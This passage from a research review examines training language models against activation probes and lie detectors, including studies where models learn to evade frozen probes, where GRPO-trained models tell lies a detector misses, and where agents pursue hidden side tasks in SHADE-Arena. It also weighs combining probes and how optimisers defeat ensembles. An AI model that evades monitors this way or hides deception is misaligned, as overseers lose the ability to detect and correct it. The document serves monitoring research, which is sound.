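Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations undid the training. It raised the harmfulness score of the Llama model trained with an updated polytope from 0.09 to 0.83, while the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at 0.12. This may be because the safety training is stored in a small adapter on top of a model that can still comply with harmful requests, and further training easily overrides it. The study mentions this explanation but does not test it. For a developer who releases model weights or lets customers fine-tune, this seems a more serious problem than the jailbreaks, because it can happen without anyone intending it.

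### Whether the property is still readable afterwards

After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the checkpoints from the updated regime. These probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. The largest drop was 0.03, for Mistral trained against the polytope. Linear probes could therefore still read the information even after training against the nonlinear polytope.

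Refitted probes still seem to work after longer training, at least on one model. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* continued training Mistral for 400 updates. The original layer-19 probe ended with an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually scored harmful answers lower than safe ones. Refitted linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87 across layers.

The fresh probes also held up on other collections of text, except for MASK. There, a fresh honesty probe had an AUROC of only 0.72 after training with a linear probe and 0.69 after training with the polytope. Training explains little of this, because a probe on the original model reached only 0.73. Despite the 0.99, the probe can't reliably detect lying in general, only the kind in its training data, where the model was instructed to lie.

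The harmfulness probes may have a similar limitation, because part of what stays readable after training may be alarming subject matter rather than harm. A fresh probe scored another of the trained Llama model's "bomb" recipes low overall but gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". Tsatsos found that probes for unsafe prompts flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that sound harmful but aren't. The study also measures readability only by AUROC, which doesn't show how many harmful answers a fresh probe would catch at 1% false positives.

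These results all come from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Frozen probes will probably also fail on larger models, because an optimiser can easily find a way to shift activations across a fixed boundary. It is harder to predict whether the property would remain as readable in a much larger model trained for thousands of steps.

### A milder case: training against toxicity probes

Wehner and Fritz never refitted a probe during training, yet their probes mostly kept working. They trained Gemma-3-1B in two ways. One was the preference training described earlier, in which a text classifier, one probe or the average of ten probes chose the answers to imitate. In the other method, the model learned to predict toxic comments from the internet while a frozen probe added a penalty:

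loss = language-modelling loss + λ · p_probe(h)

Here p_probe(h) is the probe's estimated probability that the text is toxic, and λ was 1. With ten probes, the penalty came from one probe at a time, in rotation. The method is meant for a developer who wants a model to learn from unfiltered text without becoming toxic.

Wehner and Fritz then measured toxicity on 100 prompts and checked two kinds of probe. They fitted the "held-out" probes in the table before training but did not use them in it, and they fitted the fresh probes after training.

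| Training | Toxic answers | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference, ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic comments, no probe | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, one probe | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic comments, ten probes | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

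The original model gave toxic answers to 22% or 23% of prompts. Preference training with probes therefore helped, though slightly less than the text classifier did. The penalty made almost no difference (38% against 35%, or three answers out of 100).

In the preference experiment, the optimiser never had access to the probe, so the result is not a true counterexample to the failure of frozen probes. Wehner and Fritz had the original model write all the candidate answers and scored them before training began. The model then trained only on text, and changing its activations could not improve any score. This matches the follow-up experiment, in which the reward came from a frozen base model and the original probe still worked.

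Wehner and Fritz suggest instead that preference training rewards the model for keeping the features the probe reads, because it has to tell the chosen answers from the rejected ones. This seems less convincing, because a model trained on the text classifier's choices also has to tell chosen answers from rejected ones, and the probes did worst in that run.

In the penalty runs, gradients did pass through a frozen probe, and its AUROC fell only from 0.974 to 0.942 with one probe and to 0.958 with ten. Wehner and Fritz believe that training lowered all the scores but kept their order, so a lower threshold would restore most of the accuracy. This would closely match the one-dimensional example. The damage was probably limited because the penalty put little pressure on the model. It competed with the language-modelling loss and barely changed the model's behaviour, whereas in the harmfulness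 experiments only the probe loss pulled the model away from its original outputs.

Wehner and Fritz conclude that an ensemble of probes is largely unnecessary if the developer can retrain a probe afterwards. In preference training, ten probes did better than one (0.994 against 0.938 for held-out probes), but the fresh probes improved by about as much, so the gain doesn't seem to come from protecting the old probes. In the penalty runs, ten probes were no better than one. Their conclusion may well be right for this setting, but an ensemble is meant to help when a model evades a probe, and there was little evasion here.

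### Refitting a detector in a live training run

Refitting at every step is manageable with a small detector. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a working robotics system with a detector that predicts whether a robot's attempt at a task will fail. The detector reads the movements that the robot's control model outputs, not the model's activations, so it isn't an activation probe, but the engineering problem is similar. As the robot improves during reinforcement learning, a detector fitted to its early attempts goes out of date.

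Huang and colleagues retrain the detector from scratch at every training step. The detector has only about 24,000 parameters, and the retraining runs in the background so that it doesn't delay the robot's training. The new detector takes over at the next step. During the first two training steps, the detector only flags attempts and doesn't stop them.

The detector's training data combines up to 400 recent attempts with a fixed set of 200 from before reinforcement learning began. The fixed set supplies examples of failure, which the detector still needs as the robot improves and fails less often. A language model that was becoming less harmful would likewise produce fewer harmful answers. The fixed set of labelled answers in the harmfulness experiments solves this problem too, with the advantage that the developer can run the old text through the new model to get current activations.

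The system also resets the threshold at every step to the 95th percentile of the scores of successful attempts, plus a margin of 0.02. This keeps false alarms at roughly 5% or below as the scores drift. A monitor that must keep false alarms below 1% would use the 99th percentile.

The detector ends hopeless attempts early so that the robot can start new ones. With it, training on one simulated task needed 2.9 times fewer interactions to match the final success rate of the default setup. But the reward depends only on whether the robot completes the task, not on the detector's score, so the robot's control model is not trained to evade the detector. The result therefore shows that frequent refitting is practical, but not that it works against a model trained to evade detection.

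This design would be harder to use with a language model. The robot's simulator reports whether each attempt succeeded, so every new example comes with a correct label, but no comparable source of labels exists for deception. Resetting the threshold can also hide a failing detector, so a developer who copied this design would need to check at every refit how many known bad cases still score above the new threshold.

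## When a detector in the training signal yields honesty and when evasion

Refitting a detector throughout training takes effort, so a developer may prefer to fit it once and use it only to help label the training data. Frozen probes failed in the harmfulness experiments, where gradients passed through them into the model. The outcome is less predictable when the detector affects only the labels. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained models this way. Some rarely lied, while others lied in about nine out of ten answers, mostly undetected.

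### From the detector to the reward

The DolusChat dataset has about 65,000 examples. Each contains a system prompt with several facts, a user's question about them, and a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended inappropriate content to underage users, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if the system prompt directly contradicts it, so nobody has to work out what the model believes.

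The experiment simulates two groups of labellers. Cheap labellers don't notice lies and tend to prefer them to the truth, while expensive labellers recognise every lie and prefer the truth. The expensive labellers check 5% of the examples, and the developer fits a linear probe to the results. The probe reads the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at the last token of each answer. An expensive labeller then reviews any of the remaining answers that the probe flags.

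Cundy and Gleave simulated the labellers with fixed rewards: 1 for a truthful answer, 2 for a lie that the probe misses and −1 for a lie that it catches. The chance that a labeller prefers the lie in a pair is

P(lie preferred) = exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth))

An undetected lie therefore beats the truth 73% of the time. For a detected lie, the formula gives 12%. Cundy and Gleave give 5%, which would be correct if the gap were three points instead of two.

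They trained models on these labels with two methods, DPO and GRPO. DPO trains the model directly on the labelled pairs, without having it write any answers. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, needs a reward model, which is a second network trained on the pairs to predict which answers labellers prefer. The model being trained writes eight answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and GRPO makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

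As in Wehner and Fritz's preference training, the probe never reads the activations of the model being trained, so that model can evade the probe only by writing different answers.

### How the results depend on recall

Cundy and Gleave varied the probe's recall by moving its threshold. GRPO training with a probe at 95% recall produced a model that lied in 8% of its answers, while training with one at 57% recall produced a model that lied in 93%. The lying rate changes abruptly between these two points, at a recall of 70% to 75% according to the paper's main results but at about 60% according to an appendix.

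DPO models changed gradually and lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of detector recall. One trained with 82% recall lied in 15% of its answers. GPT-4o judged which answers were lies and agreed with human labels 91% of the time. Its error rate makes the difference between 8% and 15% uncertain but is too small to explain the difference between 8% and 93%.

An "honest" result here mostly means that the model stayed honest. The original Llama model lied in 22% of its answers before this training, often in examples where the system prompt said that outsiders had compromised the assistant. Cundy and Gleave warn that results may differ for a model that hasn't already been trained to be honest. Their experiments show that a good detector can stop flawed labels from teaching a model to lie, but they are weaker evidence that it could make a model honest if it already lies most of the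 time.

### The recall at which lying stops paying

Let g be the extra reward for an undetected lie over the truth, p the loss from a detected lie compared with the truth, and q the chance that the probe catches the lie. Lying pays on average when

(1 − q)·g > q·p, or equivalently q < g / (g + p)

In this experiment g is 1 and p is 2, so lying earns less on average than telling the truth once the probe catches more than a third of lies. At 70% recall, a model that lied at random would average 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1, compared with 1 for telling the truth. Yet GRPO models at about that level of recall lied most of the time.

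They could gain by doing this because their lies weren't random. The 70% is the probe's recall on the lies in the dataset, and Cundy and Gleave found that the trained models' lies almost always evaded the probe used in training. A larger penalty would deter lies that the probe sometimes detects, but no penalty can deter lies that it never detects. With p raised to 9, lying is worthwhile only if the probe detects fewer than one lie in ten.

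Whether a model learns to tell lies that the detector misses depends on the reward model. Labellers prefer the lie in 12% of pairs where it is detected and 73% where it isn't, so at 70% recall they prefer it in about 30% of pairs overall (0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 73%). If the reward model can't distinguish detected lies from undetected ones, it will score all lies below the truth, because labellers usually prefer the truth. If it can distinguish them, it will score undetected lies above the truth, and GRPO will move the model towards them.

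When the probe has higher recall, the reward model has fewer undetected lies to learn from. Of 60,000 lies, a probe with 70% recall misses 18,000, while one with 90% recall misses 6,000. Cundy and Gleave measured the effect on a more powerful reward model, trained on the true rewards instead of the labellers' choices. It recognised about 55% of undetected lies when the probe's recall was 70%, and about 35% when it was 88%. Over the same increase in recall, the share of lies in the GRPO model's answers fell from about 90% to about 25%.

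Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's accuracy alone can explain such a large fall. It might explain more than they allow, because GRPO keeps pushing the model towards whichever kind of answer scores higher. A small change in the reward model's scores can reverse which kind that is, and so greatly change the model's behaviour.

### How the KL penalty limits the search

The GRPO model maximises its reward minus a KL penalty:

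J = R − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training. The reference model, π₀, is a copy of Llama fine-tuned on the answers labellers preferred, and it rarely lies.

At about 70% recall, deception rose as β fell. Roughly 90% of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero when β was large. At about 90% recall, β had a much weaker effect on deception.

A simplified calculation suggests why the two interact. Suppose a fraction ε of the reference model's answers are lies of some particular kind, and the reward model scores them as if the probe would catch a fraction q. Switching entirely to this kind of lie raises the reward from 1 to 2 − 3q, a gain of 1 − 3q. The KL divergence of a model that gives only such answers is ln(1/ε), so the switch pays when

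1 − 3q > β · ln(1/ε)

The table shows the rarest kind of lie that would be worth learning for several values of q and β.

| Predicted chance of detection, q | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 148 |
| 10% | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 33 |
| 20% | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 7 |
| Over 33% | never | never | never |

A larger β rules out lies that the reference model would seldom tell. If the reward model's estimated chance of detection is above one third for every kind of lie, lying has a lower expected reward than honesty even without a KL penalty. This is consistent with the weak effect of β at 90% recall, which Cundy and Gleave also attribute to the reward model's failure to identify the few undetected lies.

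A lie that would earn more reward than the truth may never appear in training. Cundy and Gleave trained for 150,000 episodes. If each episode is one answer, a lie with odds of 1 in 22,000 would appear about seven times at its initial rate, and one with odds of 1 in 485 million almost certainly wouldn't appear. When an undetected lie does appear, GRPO reinforces it strongly. In a group of seven truthful answers scoring 1 and one lie scoring 2, the average is 1.125, so the lie is 0.875 above average and each truthful answer is 0.125 below. Training can also reach an undetected lie in stages, because a lie that is only somewhat less likely to be caught already scores higher than other lies.

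DPO does not search this way. It trains on one truthful and one deceptive answer per prompt, so it can learn how often labellers prefer lies but has little chance to learn which lies the probe misses. This would explain why deception under DPO rose gradually as recall fell, and why changing β made no significant difference.

Very low values of β also damaged the answers. At 0.001, every answer followed the same template, which a developer would notice after reading a few. At the default value of 0.1, the answers were varied and fluent, so evasion would be much harder to notice.

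### How realistic the favourable conditions are

Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector with more than 90% recall, a strong KL penalty towards an honest model, and an off-policy method such as DPO, which trains on answers the model did not write itself. They also recommend extra monitors that are not used for labelling.

The first condition is hard to meet. Their probe reached about 91% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, but on the same kind of data it was trained on. The probe Zhang and colleagues tested on agents caught far fewer bad cases at the same false-positive rate. A developer could lower the threshold to raise recall, but would then have to review many more cases.

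Cundy and Gleave also tried a version that skipped the reviews and gave every flagged answer a reward of −1, including truthful answers flagged by mistake. In a typical case with 60,000 lies, 80% recall and 1% false positives, this would save 48,600 expensive labels. In preliminary results, the models were mostly honest at 80% to 90% recall, but deception rose again above 90%, where false positives became common. Each false positive gives the reward model another example of what the probe reacts to besides lying.

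A developer may also not need the detector in this setup. Half of the answers in DolusChat are lies, so a probe with 80% recall sends at least 40% of all answers to expensive labellers. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that random checks might work as well. The detector is more useful when lies are rare. If 1% of answers were lies, a probe with the same recall and a 1% false positive rate would send about 1.8% of answers for review and catch 80% of the lies. Randomly checking the same number of answers would catch about 1.8% of the lies.

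Larger models could make evasion more or less likely. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.981 on a 1-billion-parameter model to 0.995 on a 70-billion-parameter model, but a larger reward model would probably need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected. GRPO runs on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size. Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models are using smaller and smaller values of β, so the strong KL penalty may not be practical for the largest models.

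### Whether developers should train on internals at all

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the techniques they use to inspect its thinking. His reasons are the two worries mentioned earlier, that the model will learn evasion and that the developer will lose the monitor.

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda (2026), who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues against treating the use of internals in training as a forbidden research area. He points out that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but not on internals. Using internals might also help developers specify goals that they can't specify through behaviour, such as doing the right thing for the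 right reasons and not only because someone is watching. He isn't sure that using internals to train frontier models would be good for safety, but he defends research into the question.

Mowshowitz's claim that such training teaches evasion rests mainly on evidence about chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* reports that penalising "bad thoughts" in this text didn't stop most misbehaviour and led models to hide their intent. The claim is too strong as a general rule for activation probes, since Cundy and Gleave obtained honest models with a good detector and refitted probes reduced harmfulness. Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's more careful version from 2022, that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts optimises partly for better thoughts and partly for thoughts that are harder to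 detect. Yudkowsky's version fits the evidence well, and recall and the KL penalty affect how much of each the developer gets.

The length of training also matters. In OpenAI's experiment, as Mowshowitz describes it, adding the monitor to the reward was a strict improvement early in training, and the evasion came later. This counts against his claim that even a remarkably small amount of pressure is too much, but it is also a reason to distrust encouraging results from short runs.

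OpenAI has published some more evidence on small amounts of pressure. It found that it had accidentally let automated graders read the models' chains of thought in some of its reinforcement learning runs, and that the graders' scores had fed into the reward. It presented evidence that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

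Mowshowitz has better support for his claim that the pressure is hard to avoid. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed chains of thought to the training signal for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. One of these errors went unnoticed for a long time. Mowshowitz also argues that any use of a monitor's output that affects a model, however indirectly, applies some pressure. Cundy and Gleave's results support this. Their probe influenced the labels used to train a reward model, and the final model trained with that reward model still learned to evade the probe.

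When a model learns to evade its monitor, the developer may still be able to restore detection by training a new probe or lowering the threshold. In the harmfulness experiments, the original probe lost most of its accuracy, but a newly trained one worked. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, many of the evasive model's lies scored below the threshold but well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them, though with more false alarms. Either remedy requires the developer to suspect a problem, and a developer who looked only at the number of alarms would think the model had become honest.

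Nanda suggests that training on internals might often work because gradient descent tends to find the easiest solution, so a detector only needs to be harder to beat than the desired behaviour is to learn. In the simple case calculated above, telling the truth earns the model one point less reward than an undetected lie. The gap could be much larger on a coding task that the model can't solve honestly, and the detector would have to be correspondingly harder to beat.

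He also argues that nobody has yet shown internals to be a dependable way to audit models, and says he doesn't trust any existing lie detector. If he's right, developers have less to lose by training on one. But a detector too weak for auditing probably also has the low recall that led GRPO models to lie, which is a reason not to train on it.

Nanda worries more about training against regularly refitted probes than against frozen ones. He expects a fresh probe to work after training against a frozen one, but thinks repeated refitting will eventually make the property impossible to probe. The harmfulness experiments support his view of frozen probes but don't yet show the damage he expects from refitting. But even the longer follow-up run covered only 400 updates of one fairly small model, and the damage could take far more training to appear.

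A commenter on Nanda's post raises what seems the most serious objection to his position. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and one who trains on the chain of thought can still check the activations, but one who trains on the activations has nothing further upstream to check. Nanda replies that internals aren't a single thing, so if linear probes stop working, nonlinear probes or probes for other concepts might still work. This is plausible, but developers need to test it for each monitor they hope to keep. The commenter also expects laboratories to assume a useful technique is safe until someone proves otherwise.

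Nanda doesn't expect frontier laboratories to adopt these methods soon, because changing their training systems would be a nuisance. Another commenter estimates that the work would take a few days at most, and Nanda concedes that adding a probe's score to the reward would be easier than the other methods. At least one company, the interpretability company Goodfire, is already building tools of this kind and says it wants to intervene on training to change what models learn. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, Goodfire has announced a private beta of a training platform, along with a reproduction of its own method for using probes as rewards.

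The same post argues that the real danger is training on every reliable monitor a developer has. Avoiding that seems a better rule than banning all training on monitors. A developer could then train on one detector, provided that others stay out of the training signal and are good enough to show whether the model has become honest or only evasive.

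## Combining probes across layers and types

Using several monitors helps only if they miss different cases. The benefit also depends on how the developer combines their scores into one decision, because some combinations amount to little more than a single probe.

### Rules for combining scores

The simplest rule averages the scores and raises an alarm if the average is above a threshold. For K linear probes at the same layer, the average is

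(1/K) Σ_k (w_k·h + b_k) = w̄·h + b̄

where w̄ and b̄ are the averages of the probes' weights and constants. The right-hand side is just another linear probe, with one flat boundary. It may still be a better probe than any of its members. Suppose the probes have an average cosine similarity of 0.25, like Wehner and Fritz's ten. If they share one common direction and otherwise differ at random, each of them points about 60° away from it, while their average is only about 29° away. So averaging removes noise, but an opponent still faces one linear probe. (Averaging probabilities instead of raw scores can bend the boundary a little, since the function that turns a score into a probability is curved.)

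Under the any-fires rule, the monitor raises an alarm if the highest of the K scores is above zero. An activation passes only if it lies on the benign side of every probe's boundary, so the accepted region is an intersection of K half-spaces, which is a polytope. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses this rule for its polytope detectors. It fits them by requiring benign tokens to pass every probe but assigning each harmful token to a single probe that has to catch it, which lets different probes specialise in different kinds of harm.

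The two rules can behave very differently. In the earlier example, benign activations are at zero and harmful ones are at +3 and −3. One probe has the score h − 1.5 and catches the group at +3, and another has the score −h − 1.5 and catches the group at −3. Under the any-fires rule, they catch both groups without flagging the benign cases. Their average is −1.5 everywhere, so it never fires.

A vote raises an alarm when at least a set number of the K probes fire. This suppresses isolated false alarms, but also correct alarms when only one probe recognises an unusual case. In the example, a rule that required both probes to fire would never raise an alarm either.

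The last option is to train one classifier on several layers together. The linear version joins the activations end to end into one long vector and has the score

z = Σ_ℓ w_ℓ·h(ℓ) + b

Averaging the scores of linear probes at different layers is a special case of a linear probe that takes all those layers as input. Training that probe jointly chooses all the weights together, so it can use relations between layers that separately fitted probes can't. For example, if it puts weights w on one layer and −w on the layer before, it computes w·(h(ℓ+1) − h(ℓ)), which depends only on what the model added to the residual stream between the two.

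### How much of the space K probes cover

If W is the matrix whose rows are the weights of K linear probes at one layer, changing the activation by δ changes the probes' scores by Wδ. W has rank at most K, so a d-dimensional activation can change in at least d − K independent directions without affecting any score. For a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, that leaves at least 4,080 directions with 16 probes and 4,032 with 64.

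This count overstates the defender's problem. The behaviour persists only if the model's later layers can use the harmful information, and most of those 4,080 directions may be useless for that. Still, no realistic number of linear probes can cover the whole space. Extra probes help if they cover usable directions that the existing probes miss. Going from 1 probe to 64 may have made so little difference in the harmfulness experiments because the added probes covered few such directions.

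Using probes at different layers also constrains the model, because a change at layer 10 carries through the residual stream to layer 20, where it might raise a second probe's score. But a single early change could also lower the scores at every later layer, much as training against one probe at layer 19 spoiled the original probes at most other layers. Spreading probes over many layers therefore doesn't guarantee separate chances to catch the model.

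### What independent errors would buy

Suppose five probes each catch 80% of harmful cases. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss a harmful case is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. If they all miss the same cases, the chance is 20%, the same as with one probe.

The any-fires rule also raises the false alarm rate. If each of the five probes wrongly flags 1% of benign cases and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a given benign case is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%.

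| Rule for five probes | Harmful cases missed, independent errors | Benign cases flagged, independent errors | Harmful cases missed, identical errors | Benign cases flagged, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one fires | 0.032% | 4.9% | 20% | 1% |
| At least three fire | 5.8% | 0.001% | 20% | 1% |

For a fair comparison with a single probe, the any-fires ensemble should also flag only 1% of benign cases. Each of its five probes could then flag only 0.2%, so each probe's recall would fall. If it fell from 80% to 60% and the probes' errors were independent, the ensemble would miss 0.4⁵, or about 1%, of harmful cases, compared with 20% for the single probe.

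Real probes fall somewhere between the two extremes, and as probes are added, the errors they share soon account for most of what the ensemble misses. Suppose each of five probes catches 80% of harmful cases overall, but 10% of harmful cases fool all five, and the probes err independently on the rest. The ensemble then misses about 10% of harmful cases, and adding more probes with the same blind spot wouldn't help. A developer with a set of known harmful cases should therefore measure the share that every probe misses, which is a better guide to the ensemble's performance than the recall of each probe.

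### Why independence doesn't survive an optimiser

The 0.032% figure applies to harmful cases drawn at random, but an optimiser attacking the whole ensemble searches for cases that evade it. Under the any-fires rule, it has to lower every score that is above the threshold, so if it succeeds, it ends on a case that all the probes miss, however rare such cases are in random draws. A low correlation between the probes' errors on ordinary data is weak evidence about whether such cases exist or how hard they are to find.

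The ensemble may still make the search harder. If the probes' errors were independent, an attacker who submitted random harmful cases would need five attempts on average to get past one probe and 3,125 to get past all five. That is a serious obstacle for someone who writes each attempt by hand and might lose their account after a few alarms, but much less of one for an automated search that learns from each attempt. Worse, an input that evades one monitor often evades others. A developer can make inputs that all the monitors miss harder to find by keeping some of the monitors secret or choosing them at random, which a later section discusses.

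The same argument arose years earlier in image classification. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three combinations of weak defences against altered images to see whether any made a strong one. The first compared a classifier's output on an image with its output on two simplified copies. The second joined a general classifier to specialists in classes that attacks often confuse. The third flagged an image if any of three unrelated detectors did, including the one by Metzen, Genewein and colleagues that reads a network's inner layers. An attacker who knew the defence defeated all three combinations with small changes to the images.

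The combinations did make attacks harder. Against the three unrelated detectors, an attacker had to change an image 60% more on average than against an undefended classifier. But this was barely more than the best single detector already required, and the change remained imperceptible.

He and colleagues also measured how often images that evaded one detector evaded another. Images that evaded either of the first two detectors also evaded the third 92% to 96% of the time, but images that evaded the third evaded the others only 18% to 21% of the time. A detector that nearly always fails when the others do adds its false alarms to the ensemble but little protection, so it is worth measuring the overlap in both directions before adding a probe.

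One response was to use many more members and make them more varied. In *ATHENA* (2020), each member is a classifier trained on images transformed in a different way, and a strategy such as majority voting combines their outputs. The rationale is that no two or three transformations work against every kind of attack, but the members of a large and diverse set can compensate for each other's weaknesses. This is a good argument about a range of known attacks, but it doesn't by itself address the objection that an adaptive attack targets the vote as a whole.

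The analogy with probes is imperfect. The image detectors mostly looked for traces of tampering, which an attacker can remove without losing anything. A probe may be reading information that the model needs for the harmful behaviour, which would be harder to remove. This protects the defender only if the probes read the information the model actually uses, and a probe can score well by reading something that is only correlated with it.

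### Reading every layer at once

Anthropic's production probe extends the joint approach to every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. Cunningham and colleagues trained this linear probe on the layers' concatenated activations to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break earlier defences, with the threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, and every probe that used fewer layers did worse.

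There is also little reason to limit a probe to a few layers, since reading all of them takes little computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers at each, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the layer, the training facts, the choice of tokens and the instructions that told the model to be honest or dishonest. The layer explained only 2.7% of the variation in AUROC, while the instructions explained 70.6%. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 5.8% and 71.0%.

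These findings are compatible. If the layers carry similar information with different noise, the choice of a single layer matters little, but a probe that reads all of them can still do better. The measures also differ, since AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold and Anthropic's test used a very strict one. The 2.7% also depends on which layers and instructions the researchers tested. They used three layers (20, 25 and 31) and dozens of instructions, and including the first few layers might have made the choice of layer look more important.

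The results in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) can't be used as evidence for any choice of layer, because Mitra has since found errors in the evaluation code and says that the paper's empirical results are not supported. The paper had reported that probes at the first few layers mostly failed on unfamiliar versions of an attack, while slightly deeper probes mostly worked.

Mitra stands by the paper's theoretical argument that a defence checking whether activations look benign at a single layer cannot respond to an attack whose activations do look benign there. This is close to true by definition. It also applies to a monitor that reads every layer, if the activations look benign to it across all layers taken together. Reading more layers can make such activations harder to produce, but can't rule them out.

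### Averaging layers against reading them jointly

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on some of the largest open models. FIBS is their dataset of 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model states something it believes to be false. In nearly all of them, the statement contradicts a well-known fact or something earlier in the transcript, so the label doesn't depend on which model the researchers probe. They trained four kinds of probe on FIBS, all with access to the same six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the way through the model.

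Two of the four average separate probes, one per layer. In the linear ensemble each layer has a linear probe, and in the MLP ensemble each has a small neural network with 256 hidden units. To score an agent's latest action, the researchers add a question to the transcript, such as whether the agent did anything the user hadn't asked for. They run the probes on two versions, one in which the agent answers "No" and one in which it answers "Yes", and calculate

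s = (1/|L|) Σ_ℓ [σ(z_ℓ(No)) − σ(z_ℓ(Yes))]

Here σ turns a layer's score into a probability that the answer is false, and L is the set of layers in use. If the agent has secretly done something else, "No" is the lie and the difference should be large. Taking the difference cancels anything that raises the score for both answers, such as alarming subject matter.

The rule drops any layer whose probe had a training loss of 0.6 or more, where guessing gives 0.69. The worst layer had a loss of 0.51, so the rule dropped none and the result is a plain average of six layers. Each layer's difference lies between −1 and 1, so one layer can add at most about 0.17 to the average. If only one layer's probe detects a lie, the other five can easily outweigh it.

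The other two probes read the layers jointly. EFC (early-fusion covariance) concatenates the activations from the six layers at each token, compresses them to 64 numbers, and uses their averages and how they vary together across tokens. The axial probe is a small transformer that passes information between tokens and between layers.

The main test used SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated office-like tasks. The agent has an innocent main job, and in half the runs it is also instructed to pursue a hidden side task. The probes had to flag the agent's steps from the moment it began the side task. The table gives recall at a 1% false positive rate for four of the nine models: Nvidia's three Nemotron-3 models, which range from about 30 to 550 billion parameters, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

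| Model | Linear ensemble | MLP ensemble | Axial | EFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 18.7% | 23.2% | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 16.1% | 28.6% | 38.6% | 32.9% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% | 39.2% | 29.9% | 29.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.4% | 30.5% | 61.2% | 64.5% |

No approach did best in every case. On Kimi K3, the joint readers caught at least twice as many steps as either ensemble, but on Nemotron-3 Ultra the simplest method did best. The gap on Kimi K3 seems real, because it reappears on BashArena, a separate set of tasks. The joint readers had AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99 there, whichever question the researchers asked, compared with 0.73 to 0.85 for the ensembles.

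The difference may come from reading the layers jointly, or from the joint readers' use of all the tokens in the last exchange, while the ensembles use only one. The study doesn't separate the two effects. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since on Kimi K3 the MLP ensemble had about 11 million parameters and EFC had half as many.

A developer couldn't have predicted the winner on SHADE-Arena from held-out FIBS data either. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the joint readers separated truth from falsehood almost perfectly on the FIBS data, with AUROCs above 0.997, while the single-layer linear probes averaged 0.969. But the linear ensemble beat the joint readers on SHADE-Arena. A flexible joint reader can learn more patterns that hold only in its training data, so the developer needs to compare the options on tasks like those in deployment. The thresholds in the table also come from the benign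 steps of the test itself, which a developer wouldn't have in advance.

Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend the joint readers, partly because they also did better at detecting when a model, after receiving a hint, gave an answer it didn't believe. That seems reasonable, but the evidence comes from models that hadn't been trained to evade the probes. A joint reader gives an optimiser one score to lower, as an average does. These tests can't show whether that score is harder to lower than six separate ones.

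### One broad probe or several narrow ones

Probes can also differ in what they detect. Natarajan and colleagues argue that deception takes several forms and that a single probe for all of them will always be mediocre. They started from a standard method in which the model's response is a plain factual statement and the system prompt tells it to be either honest or deceptive. The probe learns to use the activations on the response to predict which prompt the model received. They then rewrote the prompts to target particular kinds of deception, such as concealment, exaggeration and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

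The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement, chosen on separate validation examples, reached 0.721. Picking the best targeted probe for each dataset gave 0.797.

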